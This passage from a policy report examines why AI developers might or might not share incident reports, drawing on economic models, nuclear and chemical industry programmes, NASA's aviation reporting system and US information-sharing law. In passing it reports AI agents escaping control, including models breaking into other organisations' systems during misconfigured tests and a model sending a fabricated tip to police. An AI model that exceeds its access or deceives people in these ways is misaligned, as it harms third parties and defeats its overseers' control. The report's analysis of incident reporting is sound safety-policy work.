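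When an outside body can enforce sharing, both firms benefit. Each spends less on security because it gets some protection from its partner, and its total expected cost (spending plus expected losses from breaches) falls. Security may get better or worse, since a firm may save so much that it accepts a slightly higher risk of a breach.

When firms choose freely how much to share, sharing breaks down. The simplest version of the model shows why. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each firm would spend 10 on security if it were alone, and that half of what a sharing firm spends also protects its partner. The table shows how much the first firm must spend in each case to get the same level of protection.

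| | Partner shares | Partner withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **First firm shares** | 6.67 | 10 |
| **First firm withholds** | 5 | 10 |

If both share, each spends 6.67 and receives protection worth another 3.33 from the other. If the first firm stops sharing, its partner must spend 10 again, and half of that protects the first firm, which needs to spend only 5. If the partner withholds, the first firm gains nothing by sharing. Gordon and colleagues conclude that without further incentives neither firm shares, and both end up spending 10.

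In Gordon and colleagues' model, firms suffer no embarrassment, lawsuits or lost customers when they share information. Gordon and colleagues also deliberately left out competition between the firms to study a subtler obstacle. When a firm shares information, its partner can do less work of its own, and the firm then has less to learn from that partner. The harms that worry AI developers add to this obstacle.

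However, the result depends on an assumption that may not fit developers' reports of their own failures. Gordon and colleagues assume that information from a partner makes a firm's own security spending less useful, or at least no more useful. That is reasonable if the partner shares a finished solution, such as a filter that blocks a jailbreak. But if a developer tells others that its test machines were online without its knowledge, the others will probably do more checking, because they now know where to look. If sharing prompts a partner to invest more, the result reverses and sharing becomes worthwhile. Gordon and colleagues call this possibility unrealistic for computer security. It seems more realistic for warnings about mistakes nobody had thought to look for, and a network might have more success asking members for those warnings than asking them to give away their best defences.

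The evidence at the time supported the pessimistic prediction. Gordon and colleagues cite a 2002 survey in which about 48 per cent of respondents said their company notified nobody after a security incident, and fewer than 10 per cent said it notified an ISAC. The survey doesn't show why, and some of those companies may have had no ISAC to notify, or no incident worth reporting.

Gordon and colleagues propose charging each member for the losses the other members actually suffer, and paying it a fixed sum equal to the losses those members would expect if everyone shared fully. A member that withholds a useful warning then pays for the damage. In equilibrium the charges and payments cancel out on average, but the hub would need to verify every loss and know how each member's security works, which no AI network could do today. A cruder version might be feasible, in which the hub checks whether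 the first of two members to suffer the same failure had reported it.

*The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) reached a more hopeful result by including customers in its model. Two firms compete on price, and customers who know that the firms cooperate on security feel safer buying from either. Sharing can also hurt the firms, because information may leak and drive customers away. Gal-Or and Ghose cite a real case from January 2003, when a software security company cut ties with CERT, a government-sponsored reporting centre, claiming that CERT had passed information about vulnerabilities to third parties.

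In this model, sharing and security spending reinforce each other. When one firm shares more, the other shares more and spends more on security. Larger firms share more because they spread the gains over more sales. Firms never share everything, but this follows almost directly from the assumption that leaks become costly enough near full disclosure. If one firm's sharing reduces demand for the other's products, neither shares at all.

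Gal-Or and Ghose also found that firms with more similar products share more, although one might expect close competitors to be warier of confiding in each other. Better security lets both firms avoid cutting prices, which is worth most when customers can easily switch. The finding is somewhat encouraging for AI developers, whose products are close substitutes. But part of the benefit to the firms comes from customers paying more, and effects like that make competition authorities suspicious of agreements between competitors. AI developers also compete to build the most capable model, and a report that reveals a new capability could hurt the developer that filed it in ways that a model of prices doesn't capture.

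Much depends on how customers would react to news that developers were exchanging failure reports. If it made businesses more willing to use AI agents, all the members would gain, and Gal-Or and Ghose's result might carry over. If it mainly reminded businesses that agents fail, the members would do better to keep quiet. There seems to be no good evidence about which reaction is more likely.

Gal-Or and Ghose find that firms share more when they join one after another than when they decide at the same time, because the first firm's commitment encourages the second. A network's founder could therefore get one large developer to commit publicly to a level of reporting before the others negotiate theirs. OpenAI's reporting framework resembles such a commitment, though OpenAI did not make it to a network.

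Both of these models look at firms that interact only once. *Inter-temporal Incentives in Security Information Sharing Agreements* (Naghizadeh and Liu, 2016) studies firms that share repeatedly and can make future cooperation depend on past conduct, but can't observe perfectly whether others are sharing honestly. Naghizadeh and Liu found that a common rating of each firm's conduct can help sustain cooperation, since everyone then responds to the same signal. In the simple game above, repetition gives members a reason to report only if somebody can tell who has been silent.

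### Why others can't read much into silence

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, made a well-known argument about a seller that can prove how good its product is. If the seller offers no proof, buyers suspect that it has something to hide, so a firm's silence should reveal a problem even without an inspection.

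Suppose five developers had 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 serious failures last year, and each can prove its number at no cost. If all five stayed silent, customers would assume each had the average of 2, so the developers with 0 and 1 would gain by revealing their numbers. Customers would then assume the remaining three had an average of 3, so the developer with 2 would reveal its number too. That would leave an average of 3.5, so the developer with 3 would do the same. Only the worst developer would stay silent, and everyone could work out its number. Economists call this process *unravelling*.

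If AI incidents worked this way, a network would hardly need rules, but unravelling requires everyone to know that the silent party has something it could disclose. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) showed that if a manager may have no information, investors can't tell an uninformed manager from one who is hiding bad news. Managers with bad news can therefore stay silent without investors assuming the worst.

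Dye's case is much closer to the situation of a network. In a network of ten members, two might each have a serious incident in the same quarter. If one notices its incident but keeps quiet, and the other doesn't notice, the hub receives no reports from any of the ten. Even if the hub knows roughly how common incidents are, it can assign only a one-in-ten chance that any particular member is hiding something. Silence also often has an innocent explanation. For example, Anthropic took 72 days to notice the fabricated tip that one of its models sent to the Philadelphia police.

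A member also can't easily prove that it had no incidents. It can prove that one happened by handing over the logs, but even complete logs might contain a failure that nobody has recognised. So one member's good record doesn't force the others to disclose theirs, the way it would if members could prove how few failures they had.

A hub can reduce the ambiguity by asking every member for a monthly statement, even when there is nothing to report. A senior employee would sign to say that the member had looked for incidents in specified ways and found none that met the threshold. A member could still hide an incident, but it would have to make a false statement instead of staying silent, and that would be harder to call an oversight if the incident came out later. Members would also have to say how they had looked, which would make it easier to tell careful members from careless ones.

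### The nuclear operators

The American nuclear industry's record is the best evidence against the prediction that competitors will stay silent. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The operators misread what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling, but realised their mistake in time. In March 1979, a valve stuck open in the same way at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the operators made a similar mistake, and part of the reactor core melted. The same manufacturer supplied both reactors. The presidential commission on the accident, chaired by John Kemeny, found that after the Davis-Besse incident, an engineer at the manufacturer had urged the company to send its customers clearer instructions, but the warning never reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

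Later that year, the plants' owners founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). All American operators of commercial nuclear power plants belong to it. INPO collects reports of events at members' plants, analyses them and circulates the lessons. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) explains why members take INPO seriously.

INPO rates each plant after a visit by a team that includes experienced staff on loan from other operators. It keeps the ratings confidential, but chief executives learn at an annual meeting how their plants compare with everyone else's. An executive who has neglected a plant therefore has to face the people whose opinion matters most to him. The industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, takes the ratings into account when setting premiums. It also requires INPO membership, so an operator that left INPO would lose its eligibility for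 this insurance as well as access to INPO's bulletins.

These arrangements change the numbers in the simple game. Visiting teams who read a plant's records and talk to its staff are more likely to find an event that the plant didn't report, which increases p. Insurance increases what the operator would lose if it were excluded. Neither effect depends on members being unusually public-spirited.

Peer pressure still wasn't always enough. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but its owner did little. In 1987, the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, ordered the plant to shut down after finding that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then put its case bluntly to the owner's board, and the company's top executives left. Rees treats the regulator as essential to INPO's influence because members know that if they ignore their peers, they may have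 to deal with a regulator that can close their plant.

It is hard to tell how much INPO contributed to the industry's later safety record, because every operator joined, leaving no non-members to compare, and the regulator became stricter over the same period. The law also requires operators to report many events to the regulator, so INPO never relied on goodwill alone.

AI developers share some of the nuclear operators' reasons to cooperate. After Three Mile Island, the operators feared that one more bad accident anywhere could end the industry. Similarly, a bad enough AI incident might lead governments to restrict developers that had nothing to do with it. But most American electricity companies in 1979 had their own territories and didn't compete for customers, so an operator could admit to a stuck valve without losing customers to the plant in the next state. AI developers do compete,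 and one that admits its agents broke into other organisations' systems may well lose a contract to a competitor.

### Automated Indicator Sharing

Members can leave a network even when sharing is easy if they see too little reason to stay, as a US government programme shows. In 2016 the cybersecurity agency CISA launched Automated Indicator Sharing, which lets participants exchange machine-readable signs of cyberattacks, such as suspicious internet addresses, and ways of defending against them. The service is free and voluntary, and participants use it to share information about threats, not reports of their own failures.

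In DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, traced the programme's rise and fall:

| | 2017 | 2020 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 188 | 304 | 135 | 88 | 105 |
| Items shared (millions) | 1.7 | 12.0 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 10.3 |

The number of participants fell by 65 per cent between 2020 and 2024, and the number from outside the federal government fell from 252 to 87.

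The volume of information depended on very few participants. The inspector general's 2024 review found that one federal participant, which had been sharing about 9 million items, stopped in 2022, and the collection for federal agencies shrank by 99 per cent. The tenfold rise in the total in 2024 came mainly from one cybersecurity platform that had joined that March. It supplied 89 per cent of the items in the public collection and 83 per cent of those in the federal one. A hub that tracked only the total would have missed that the programme had become dependent on a different participant.

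DHS OIG (2022) found that CISA had made limited progress in improving the quality of the information it shared, even as participation grew in 2019 and 2020.

DHS OIG blames inadequate outreach for the failure to recruit more participants and reduce the reliance on a few. That is probably part of the reason, but outreach alone wouldn't keep a company that found the information useless. DHS OIG asked 135 participants for their views and only ten replied, all of them private organisations. The participants it interviewed found the service useful, but those who stay and agree to talk about a service are likely to be the ones who like it. Former participants could say much more about why the service shrank.

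In terms of the game, participants had almost nothing to lose by either reporting or staying silent. The inspector general's account doesn't suggest that any participant lost access for failing to contribute. A network can survive this if a few members can contribute automatically, as the cybersecurity platform did by passing on data from its own clients. But relying on a few members is fragile, and automatic contributions couldn't work for reports of an organisation's own failures, because somebody has to decide to write them.

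Uncertainty about the programme's future can't have helped, since a company deciding whether to connect its systems would reasonably have wondered how long the benefits would last. The law behind the programme was due to expire on 30 September 2025, and four days before that, the inspector general reported that CISA had no final plan for what to do next. CISA said it had no immediate plans to close the service, but would weigh the cost, about $1 million a month, against a likely fall in the volume of information if the law lapsed.

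### Responsible Care

The chemical industry's voluntary Responsible Care programme is a good test of what companies do when they promise their peers to behave better and face little penalty if they don't, though it wasn't a reporting network. The main American trade association for chemical companies adopted it in 1988, four years after a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The association made taking part a condition of membership, and companies promised to follow codes on matters such as pollution prevention, safe operations and emergency planning.

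King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared toxic emissions from members' plants with those from other chemical companies' plants. Plants had to disclose these emissions to the federal government, so the study didn't rely on what companies claimed about themselves. It found that more polluting companies were more likely to take part, and that members improved more slowly than non-members after the programme began. King and Lenox argue that without explicit sanctions, some companies could benefit from the programme's reputation while doing little to earn it.

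However, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) later found, in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents*, that participation reduced accidents at members' plants. One plausible explanation is that an accident is expensive for the company that has it, whereas pollution mostly harms other people. If so, the programme worked better where members already had a self-interested reason to improve.

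Reporting your own failure is more like cutting pollution, because most of the benefit goes to others, so the King and Lenox result is the more relevant warning for AI developers. A company that has had embarrassing incidents has the most to gain from saying it belongs to a safety network, and customers may not know whether it reports anything. A network should either bar members from advertising their membership or make them meet a standard first. The standard should at least require them to submit the monthly statements and let someone check a sample of their logs.

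### Which incentives AI developers have and lack

The members of the Frontier Model Forum have several reasons to cooperate. There are only six of them, they deal with each other continually, and their systems are similar enough that they can often learn from one another's mistakes. They are also large, which should encourage sharing, according to Gal-Or and Ghose's model. A developer that fears a public backlash against the whole industry also wants its competitors to be careful, but the same fear may make it want everyone's bad news to stay private.

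Access to information can attract members. Wei and Heim describe how the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents but cannot regulate, lets outside parties take part in its investigations. These parties are more willing to take part because they get access to information about the accident. An AI network could likewise let members help investigate each other's serious incidents, which would teach their engineers far more than a one-page summary.

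Regulation can also influence whether developers take part, as it did for the nuclear operators. Wei and Heim report that China, the EU, California and South Korea had adopted incident reporting duties for general-purpose AI by November 2025. A legal duty can make a voluntary network more attractive, since a developer that must prepare a report for the government anyway can send its peers a version with little extra work. But it can discourage sharing if the network is tied too closely to the regulator. The Frontier Model Forum warns that if taking part in an exchange exposes a company to regulatory reporting requirements, the company will rationally limit what it shares. INPO avoided much of this problem by keeping its evaluations confidential while the regulator ran its own system.

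The main thing developers lack is a way to find out which of them are not reporting incidents and to make those companies worse off for it. No network sends teams from peer companies to their laboratories to look for unreported incidents. Developers also have no mutual insurer, as nuclear operators do, that could refuse to cover a company for leaving the network or being rated poorly by it. The Forum's published descriptions of its agreement include no penalty for a member that shares nothing. As long as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google stay outside the alliance behind SAFE, other developers also have less to gain from joining and therefore less to lose by not reporting.

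Kolt and colleagues propose giving reports only to developers that contribute. This rule is sensible, but a network shouldn't apply it to urgent warnings. If a hub knows that a common test setup is exposing machines to the internet and doesn't tell a member that never reports, that member's agents could harm third parties. The hub could send urgent warnings to everyone and reserve detailed analyses, comparative statistics and joint investigations for contributors.

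The network would also need to decide what counts as contributing. If it goes by the number of reports, members will send trivial ones, and a small developer that has had few incidents will look like a free rider. A better test is whether a member looks for incidents and reports the serious ones it finds.

Kolt and colleagues also suggest a bond. Each developer would pay a sum before joining and get it back in instalments as long as it took part in good faith. In the simple game, a member that stayed silent would risk losing the bond as well as its membership, and the condition for reporting becomes c ≤ p(δV + B), where B is the amount still held. With the invented values from earlier, a serious failure that cost 3 to report was not worth reporting. A bond of 1.5 raises the right side to 3, just enough to make reporting worthwhile. In practice, the bond would have to be very large to matter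 to companies that earn tens of billions of dollars a year, and members would need to trust whoever decided what good faith meant.

Making reporting less burdensome may be easier than punishing members that don't report, and legal protections and de-identification can help. But they can't fully remove the temptation Gordon and colleagues described, because a member can gain by withholding a report even when sharing it would do the member no harm. A network should therefore have a way to check on members from the start. Nuclear operators lend each other experienced staff for inspections, which seems the most promising approach to copy, although AI developers would have to restrict what a visiting competitor could see. Staff from an independent hub could do the same job with less risk to trade secrets, and could start by asking which incidents a member's engineers flagged that year that the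 member didn't report.

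## Protecting those who report and turning reports into warnings

A member is more likely to report a failure if it knows who will see the report and what they may do with it. The longest-tested model for this is the US Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which pilots and other aviation workers have used since 1976 to report their own mistakes to NASA. It was created in response to a crash that a warning from another airline might have prevented.

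### TWA Flight 514

On 1 December 1974, in bad weather, a controller cleared TWA Flight 514 for its approach to Dulles Airport, near Washington, while the plane was still 44 nautical miles away. The controller didn't give a minimum altitude, and the captain thought he could descend immediately to 1,800 feet, the altitude for a later part of the approach. He noticed that his chart gave a minimum of 3,400 feet for a nearby route over the same hills, but decided that it didn't apply to him. The plane hit a mountaintop at about 1,675 feet, and everyone on board died.

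Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline, which NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* identifies as United, had made the same mistake in the same place and landed safely. According to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) accident report, reproduced in FAA (2022), the crew reported it through an anonymous programme that the airline had started in January 1974. The airline contacted the Dulles tower and came away believing that controllers would in future clear planes for this approach about 30 miles out. It also asked several of its pilots to read the chart, and all of them read it correctly. It therefore saw no need to make a recommendation to the FAA, the aviation regulator. It sent a reminder to its own crews, but TWA's crews never received it.

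United's programme worked well by the standards of the time, and its decisions look reasonable given that it had only one report. It might have judged the risk differently had it known that others were worried too. The US Air Force had questioned the FAA's approach procedures in 1967, and in July 1970 TWA itself warned the FAA that the confusion over clearances could be disastrous. A hub that received all three concerns could have seen that the problem went well beyond one careless crew.

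It is less clear that a hub would have prevented the crash, because the FAA already had two of the three warnings. It sent its controllers a cautionary notice in December 1970, then cancelled it six months later. The NTSB listed the FAA's failure to act in time among the contributing factors. But pilots needed very little information to avoid the hazard. About half an hour before the crash, another pilot who had received a similar clearance asked the controller for the minimum altitude and landed without trouble.

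### Why NASA receives the reports

Witnesses told the NTSB that pilots and controllers had not reported unsafe conditions because they feared punishment. The FAA launched a voluntary reporting programme in the spring of 1975, but it could also fine pilots and suspend their licences. It recognised that this would put people off reporting, according to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, and that August it agreed to have NASA receive the reports instead. NASA has aviation expertise but no power to punish anyone. The FAA pays for the system and promises not to use the reports against those who file them.

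In *Safe for Whom?*, a CircleID essay, the former UN official and pilot Gabriel Accascina describes reporting his own mistake to NASA. He had clipped the corner of restricted airspace near a busy airport. Another radio call had drowned out part of the controller's message, so he thought the controller had cleared him to enter when the instruction was to "remain clear". He told NASA because it was neither the regulator nor an employer with money at stake, and because filing promptly gave him limited immunity.

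The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describes two parts to that immunity. The first protects the report. NASA will not give the FAA anything that could identify the people involved, and the FAA will not use a report, or information derived from it, to take action against anyone. This doesn't apply to reports of accidents or crimes, which NASA passes to the authorities with the names attached.

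The second part concerns the penalty. If the FAA learns about a violation in some other way, for example because a controller saw the plane on radar, it can still investigate and find that the pilot broke a rule. But it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if:

- the violation was inadvertent
- it didn't involve a crime or an accident, or show that the pilot was unqualified or incompetent
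- the FAA hasn't found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years
- the pilot can prove that he or she sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when he or she became aware of it or should have done

The immunity is therefore narrower than its reputation suggests. The violation can stay on the pilot's record, and the FAA's promise doesn't stop an employer from disciplining the pilot or a passenger from suing.

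### What happens to a report

A report like Accascina's goes through six steps, though an urgent one can produce an alert before the analysis is complete.

1. *Receipt.* NASA takes reports online and by post and stamps each with the date. Airlines can also forward copies from their internal reporting systems.
2. *Analysis.* Two analysts screen each report within five working days. They include experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics. They give every report a broad category, but select only some for detailed analysis, and combine reports about the same event into one record.
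3. *Call-back.* An analyst may phone the reporter to clear up anything the form left unclear.
4. *De-identification.* This means removing details that would reveal who made the report. The reporter's name and contact details are on a strip at the top of the form. NASA returns the strip, which serves as the reporter's proof of filing, and keeps no copy.
5. *Alert.* If the report describes a continuing hazard, NASA sends a de-identified description to an organisation that can fix it.
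6. *Publication.* The fully analysed reports go into a public database, and NASA destroys the originals. It also prints extracts in a monthly newsletter, *Callback*.

NASA has to make any follow-up call to a reporter before it de-identifies the report, because de-identification deletes the phone number. After that, NASA no longer has the reporter's name to reveal, which is a stronger safeguard than a promise of secrecy. According to the FAA, nobody has breached the system's confidentiality while NASA has run it.

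De-identified reports can keep some details. In the extracts in NASA's *General Aviation in Complex Airspace* (2026), the code "ZZZ" replaces the names of some airports, but a report about a dangerous approach to Teterboro, in New Jersey, still names the airport, without which a warning about that approach would be useless.

The system received about 400 reports a month in its early days. In June 2026 it received 11,992 and issued 35 alerts, or roughly one alert for every 340 reports, although some of the alerts probably came from earlier reports. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) lists more than 2.3 million reports and 8,150 alerts since 1976. Most reports don't lead to an alert, but they can still show which problems recur.

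Alerts often lead to small, specific fixes. After an alert about confusing taxiway markings in Los Angeles, the airport said it would enlarge a painted cross and move it closer to the runway. NASA also says the system contributed considerably to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans non-essential conversation at critical stages of a flight. NASA acknowledges that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented.

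### Removing names when there are only six members

Removing a pilot's name from an incident report protects the pilot's identity well because thousands of others could have written the same report. But only six firms participate in the Frontier Model Forum's exchange, so the details that make a report useful can also reveal which firm wrote it.

Suppose a report describes a security test that only some members run, and each of those members is equally likely to have written the report. The table shows how often a reader would correctly guess which member wrote it.

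| Members that run the test | Reader who doesn't run the test | Another member that does |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 17% | 20% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 100% |

If only two members could have written a report, an outsider who guesses will be right half the time, but the other member will always know who wrote it because it can rule itself out. That member may also be the author's closest competitor. Outsiders can guess more accurately if one member is more likely to have written the report. For example, if one of the two runs nine in ten of the tests, an outsider who always names that firm will be right about 90 per cent of the time.

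Anthropic's misconfigured tests would have been especially hard to report anonymously. If a report had mentioned a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner, that partner would have known immediately that it came from Anthropic. Other members might have guessed the source because they knew which developers used the same firm, and any later news story would have confirmed their guess.

A hub has several ways to make guessing harder:

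- **Send out the check without the story.** Members can act on "test whether your offline machines can reach an outside address" without knowing whose machine did. The hub can add details later if members need them. It should also let the author read the draft warning, since the author knows best which details would give it away.
- **Mix sources.** The hub could publish a monthly list of things to check, drawn from members' reports, public incidents and its own staff's ideas, without labelling which is which. If only half the items came from reports, an outsider choosing between two possible authors would be right about a quarter of the time.
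- **Wait for similar reports.** A hub could hold back a detailed account until three members had reported the same problem. This is reasonable for studies of long-term trends but dangerous for urgent warnings, because the second and third members would have to suffer the failure first.
- **Admit more members.** If evaluation firms, cloud providers and companies that use agents can all report, more organisations could have written any given report. But more people would also read it.

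A six-member network should assume that members will often work out who reported what. It should promise anonymity to individual employees, whom it can realistically hide among thousands of colleagues. Rules about how readers may use a report will protect the companies more than deleting their names. The Forum's agreement, for example, lets members use what they learn only for listed safety and security purposes. A network could also bar members from quoting each other's reports in sales pitches or lawsuits.

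### Pilots have less to fear than companies

A pilot who reports a mistake mainly fears one agency, and that agency can promise to waive the penalty. A developer may have to worry about customers, shareholders, several regulators and the people its agents harmed, and no single body can promise leniency for all of them.

A company also can't protect itself by having the hub destroy the original report. The company's own logs, emails and drafts would still exist, and a court could order it to hand them over. The company shouldn't destroy these records either, because investigators and victims may need them.

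Immunity is also worth less to a developer if nobody else is likely to discover the failure. Suppose the penalty for a violation is 10 units. Immunity is then worth 5 to a pilot who has a 50 per cent chance of being caught anyway, but only 0.5 to a developer who has a 5 per cent chance, and that may not outweigh the embarrassment of reporting. A reader who commented on Accascina's essay pointed out that controllers can see a plane on radar without anyone filing a report, while the public learned of many AI failures only when the developers chose to disclose them. Immunity therefore works best alongside inspections or other ways of finding unreported incidents.

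Aviation has a separate scheme for companies. AviationPros' *A Twist on Advisory Circular 00-58* (2009) describes it as a way to get airlines to disclose their violations to the FAA before its inspectors find them. The airline identifies itself to the regulator, so its protection comes from the regulator's promise of leniency. That is probably a better model for AI companies, while ASRS is a better model for their employees. A developer could need both, since an engineer may want to report a problem that management would prefer to keep quiet.

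### The legal protections

A private network's confidentiality rules bind only the members who sign them, so they can't stop a regulator from investigating or a court from ordering the hub to produce a report. SAFE launched without a safe harbour, which a private body can't grant. Accascina also notes that SAFE has no equivalent of NASA, since the participating organisations would run the system and governments could only observe.

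The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (here "the 2015 Act", to avoid confusion with the cybersecurity agency CISA) protects American companies when they share some kinds of information. Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025) summarises its protections, which cover the main legal worries about sharing.

| Worry | Why sharing raises it | What the 2015 Act does |
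|---|---|---|
| Antitrust | Competitors that exchange information may seem to be colluding | Exempts the sharing of cybersecurity information between private organisations |
| Legal privilege | Showing a lawyer's confidential advice to outsiders can end a company's right to withhold it in court | Preserves that right, along with trade secret protection |
| Freedom of information | Journalists or competitors can ask a public body for documents it holds | Exempts shared information from federal, state and local disclosure laws |
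| Personal data | Someone whose details appear in a report may sue | Limits liability for sharing details related to a threat |
| Use by government | An agency may use the information for an unrelated purpose | Limits federal agencies to cybersecurity purposes |

These protections don't excuse the failure itself. If a developer's agent breaks into a hospital's network, the Act may stop someone from suing the developer for telling its competitors how the agent got in, but the hospital can still sue over the break-in.

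To get the Act's protection from lawsuits when sharing information with the federal government, a company generally has to use the Department of Homeland Security's process. The October guidance instead asks developers to report control incidents to units at NIST and the National Security Agency, so a developer should ask its lawyers whether the protection would cover those reports.

Members can reduce several of these risks whether or not the Act applies. They can leave prices and release dates out of reports, which removes most of what would worry a competition authority. They can report what happened without their lawyers' opinion of who was at fault. They can send reports to a private hub, which freedom-of-information laws generally don't cover, though a court could still demand the reports.

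### Is the 2015 Act still in force?

The Act is in force until 11 December 2026. Congress had not passed a longer extension by early November.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 first expired on 30 September 2025. Mayer Brown (2025) explained that information shared before then kept its protection, but information shared afterwards would have none. Congress revived the Act on 12 November, but it lapsed again at the end of January 2026. On 3 February, President Trump signed an extension to 30 September, retroactive to the original expiry date, according to Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026). Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) reported that Congress passed another short extension in September, in a stopgap funding bill.

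The defence policy bill passed by the House of Representatives would renew the cyber sharing law for ten years. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that 35 business associations wrote to congressional leaders on 1 November to support the renewal. The Senate had not begun debating its own version, after a vote to do so failed in July. Federal News Network describes Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, as an obstacle to renewal because he wants the law to address free speech concerns.

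The retroactive extension helped companies that had kept sharing through the gap, but a lawyer advising one of them in October 2025 couldn't have counted on it. A network that depends on the Act should decide in advance what its members will do if the law lapses again. They could at least agree to keep sending bare technical warnings and postpone anything that includes personal data or legal advice.

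### Does it cover control incidents?

The Act covers "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures" (Inside Privacy, *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026*). Defensive measures are ways of detecting or stopping an attack. The Act defines indicators fairly broadly, to include information needed to describe a security vulnerability, a way of defeating a security control, or the harm an incident caused. But Congress wrote that definition for attacks on computer systems, while a control incident starts with a developer's own agent exceeding its limits.

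Some control incidents would probably fit in part. If an agent breaks into a network through an unknown software flaw, a defender would want to know about both the flaw and the method, whoever used them. There would be a good case for protecting reports of the techniques the models used to break in during Anthropic's misconfigured tests. It is harder to see how the misunderstanding between Anthropic and its evaluation partner would count, although that was what other developers most needed to hear about.

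Anthropic's 20 stray visa applications are an even weaker case. The model filled in a public form, so there may have been no vulnerability to describe and no security control on the website to defeat. The fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police has the same problem.

The Act therefore protects information about threats much better than a developer's reports of its own failures. According to MeriTalk, the House's bill would define AI and address AI used strictly for cybersecurity, but neither change would clearly extend the law to misbehaving agents. Until Congress or a court settles the question, a developer could split its report in two. The first part would describe technical flaws and methods in terms that fit the Act. The second would explain the developer's own mistakes, and the developer should assume that only the network's contract protects that part.

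### Does confidentiality let companies off?

Confidentiality can put a company's interests ahead of those of the people it harmed. A developer could tell five competitors about a break-in, claim to have acted responsibly, and leave the victims and its customers to find out for themselves. Accascina warns that a network may come to treat damage to a company's reputation as a danger to the public. The reader who replied to him doubted that lawmakers would offer AI companies the immunity pilots get, particularly after several weeks of disclosures about escaped agents.

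Supporters of confidential reporting can reply that the immunity need only cover the report, not the conduct it describes. The first part of the FAA's scheme works this way. If an AI network had the same rule, an organisation that Anthropic's models broke into couldn't use Anthropic's report to the network as evidence. But it could still sue using its own server records and ask a court for Anthropic's logs. The organisation would be no worse off than if Anthropic had never reported, and other developers would have received a warning.

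This reply is persuasive when the victim knows about the incident, but weaker when only the developer has evidence of it. The FAA's ban also covers information derived from a report, which is workable because controllers, other crews and radar provide independent evidence of what a plane did. If a regulator could learn about an AI incident only from the developer, the same ban would in practice protect the conduct as well as the report.

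A network could close most of this gap by making protection conditional. Most importantly, the developer should have to tell those affected, so that they can pursue their own claims. It should also have to keep its logs, and it should lose protection if it acted deliberately or failed to fix a problem it had already reported. The FAA's 10-day deadline can start when the pilot *should* have noticed the violation, and a similar rule would stop a developer from gaining time by not looking at its logs. The FAA's requirement of five years without a violation would work badly for developers, because a company that runs thousands of tests is far more likely than one pilot to have broken a rule in that time.

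The FAA's exclusion of accidents also suggests where protection should end. A developer that finds an open connection before a test begins could get strong protection, since the public would otherwise probably never hear about it. If the agent has already caused serious harm, the case for an open investigation is much stronger. The developer should still warn the network, but shouldn't expect that to limit the investigation.

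Accascina proposes keeping reports confidential and making the lessons public by default. Any exceptions would be narrow, documented, open to review and limited in time. The company involved could correct errors and point out specific dangers, but it wouldn't have the final say. That seems right, because developers outside the network can make the same mistakes. But a small network would have to write the public version carefully, since journalists could use it to guess who wrote the report.

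### When nobody acts on the reports

On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on board. The helicopter's route passed close to the approach to one of the runways.

The NTSB found many earlier warnings. According to its figures, the airport had 944,179 commercial operations between October 2021 and December 2024, and 15,214 "close-proximity events" between commercial planes and helicopters, or about 13 a day (Michigan Public, 2025). In 85 of these events, or about one every two weeks, the aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically.

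NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy said the data came from a voluntary safety reporting system that the FAA "could have used any time", according to FlightGlobal. Most of the 15,214 events may have been harmless, since aircraft near a busy airport often pass fairly close to each other, but that explanation is less convincing for the 85 closest events.

Investigators said the near-collisions were reviewed case by case, according to Gizmodo's *FAA Could Have Prevented Fatal D.C. Plane Collision, Investigation Finds*. This makes it easy to miss a badly placed route, because each event may seem to have its own cause, such as a pilot flying too high or misjudging a distance. The common factor appears only when someone maps the events together and counts them. The FAA was also supposed to review helicopter routes every year, but the NTSB found no evidence that it had done so.

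Better analysis might not have been enough. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* says that local controllers and helicopter operators had raised concerns about known conflict areas, and that the FAA didn't act on their recommendations. It also says that the Army took only a limited part in safety reporting systems and had no programme for monitoring flight data from its helicopters near major airports. This left the Army poorly placed to notice how often its helicopters flew too high.

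NASA's system can't solve this problem alone, because NASA has no authority to order a fix. In the Teterboro report published in August 2026, a controller described a small plane crossing the path of a jet and wrote, "Controllers have been screaming about this for years." NASA doesn't verify the reports it publishes, so the claim may be exaggerated. But if it is accurate, a well-run reporting system can publicize a hazard without getting anyone to fix it.

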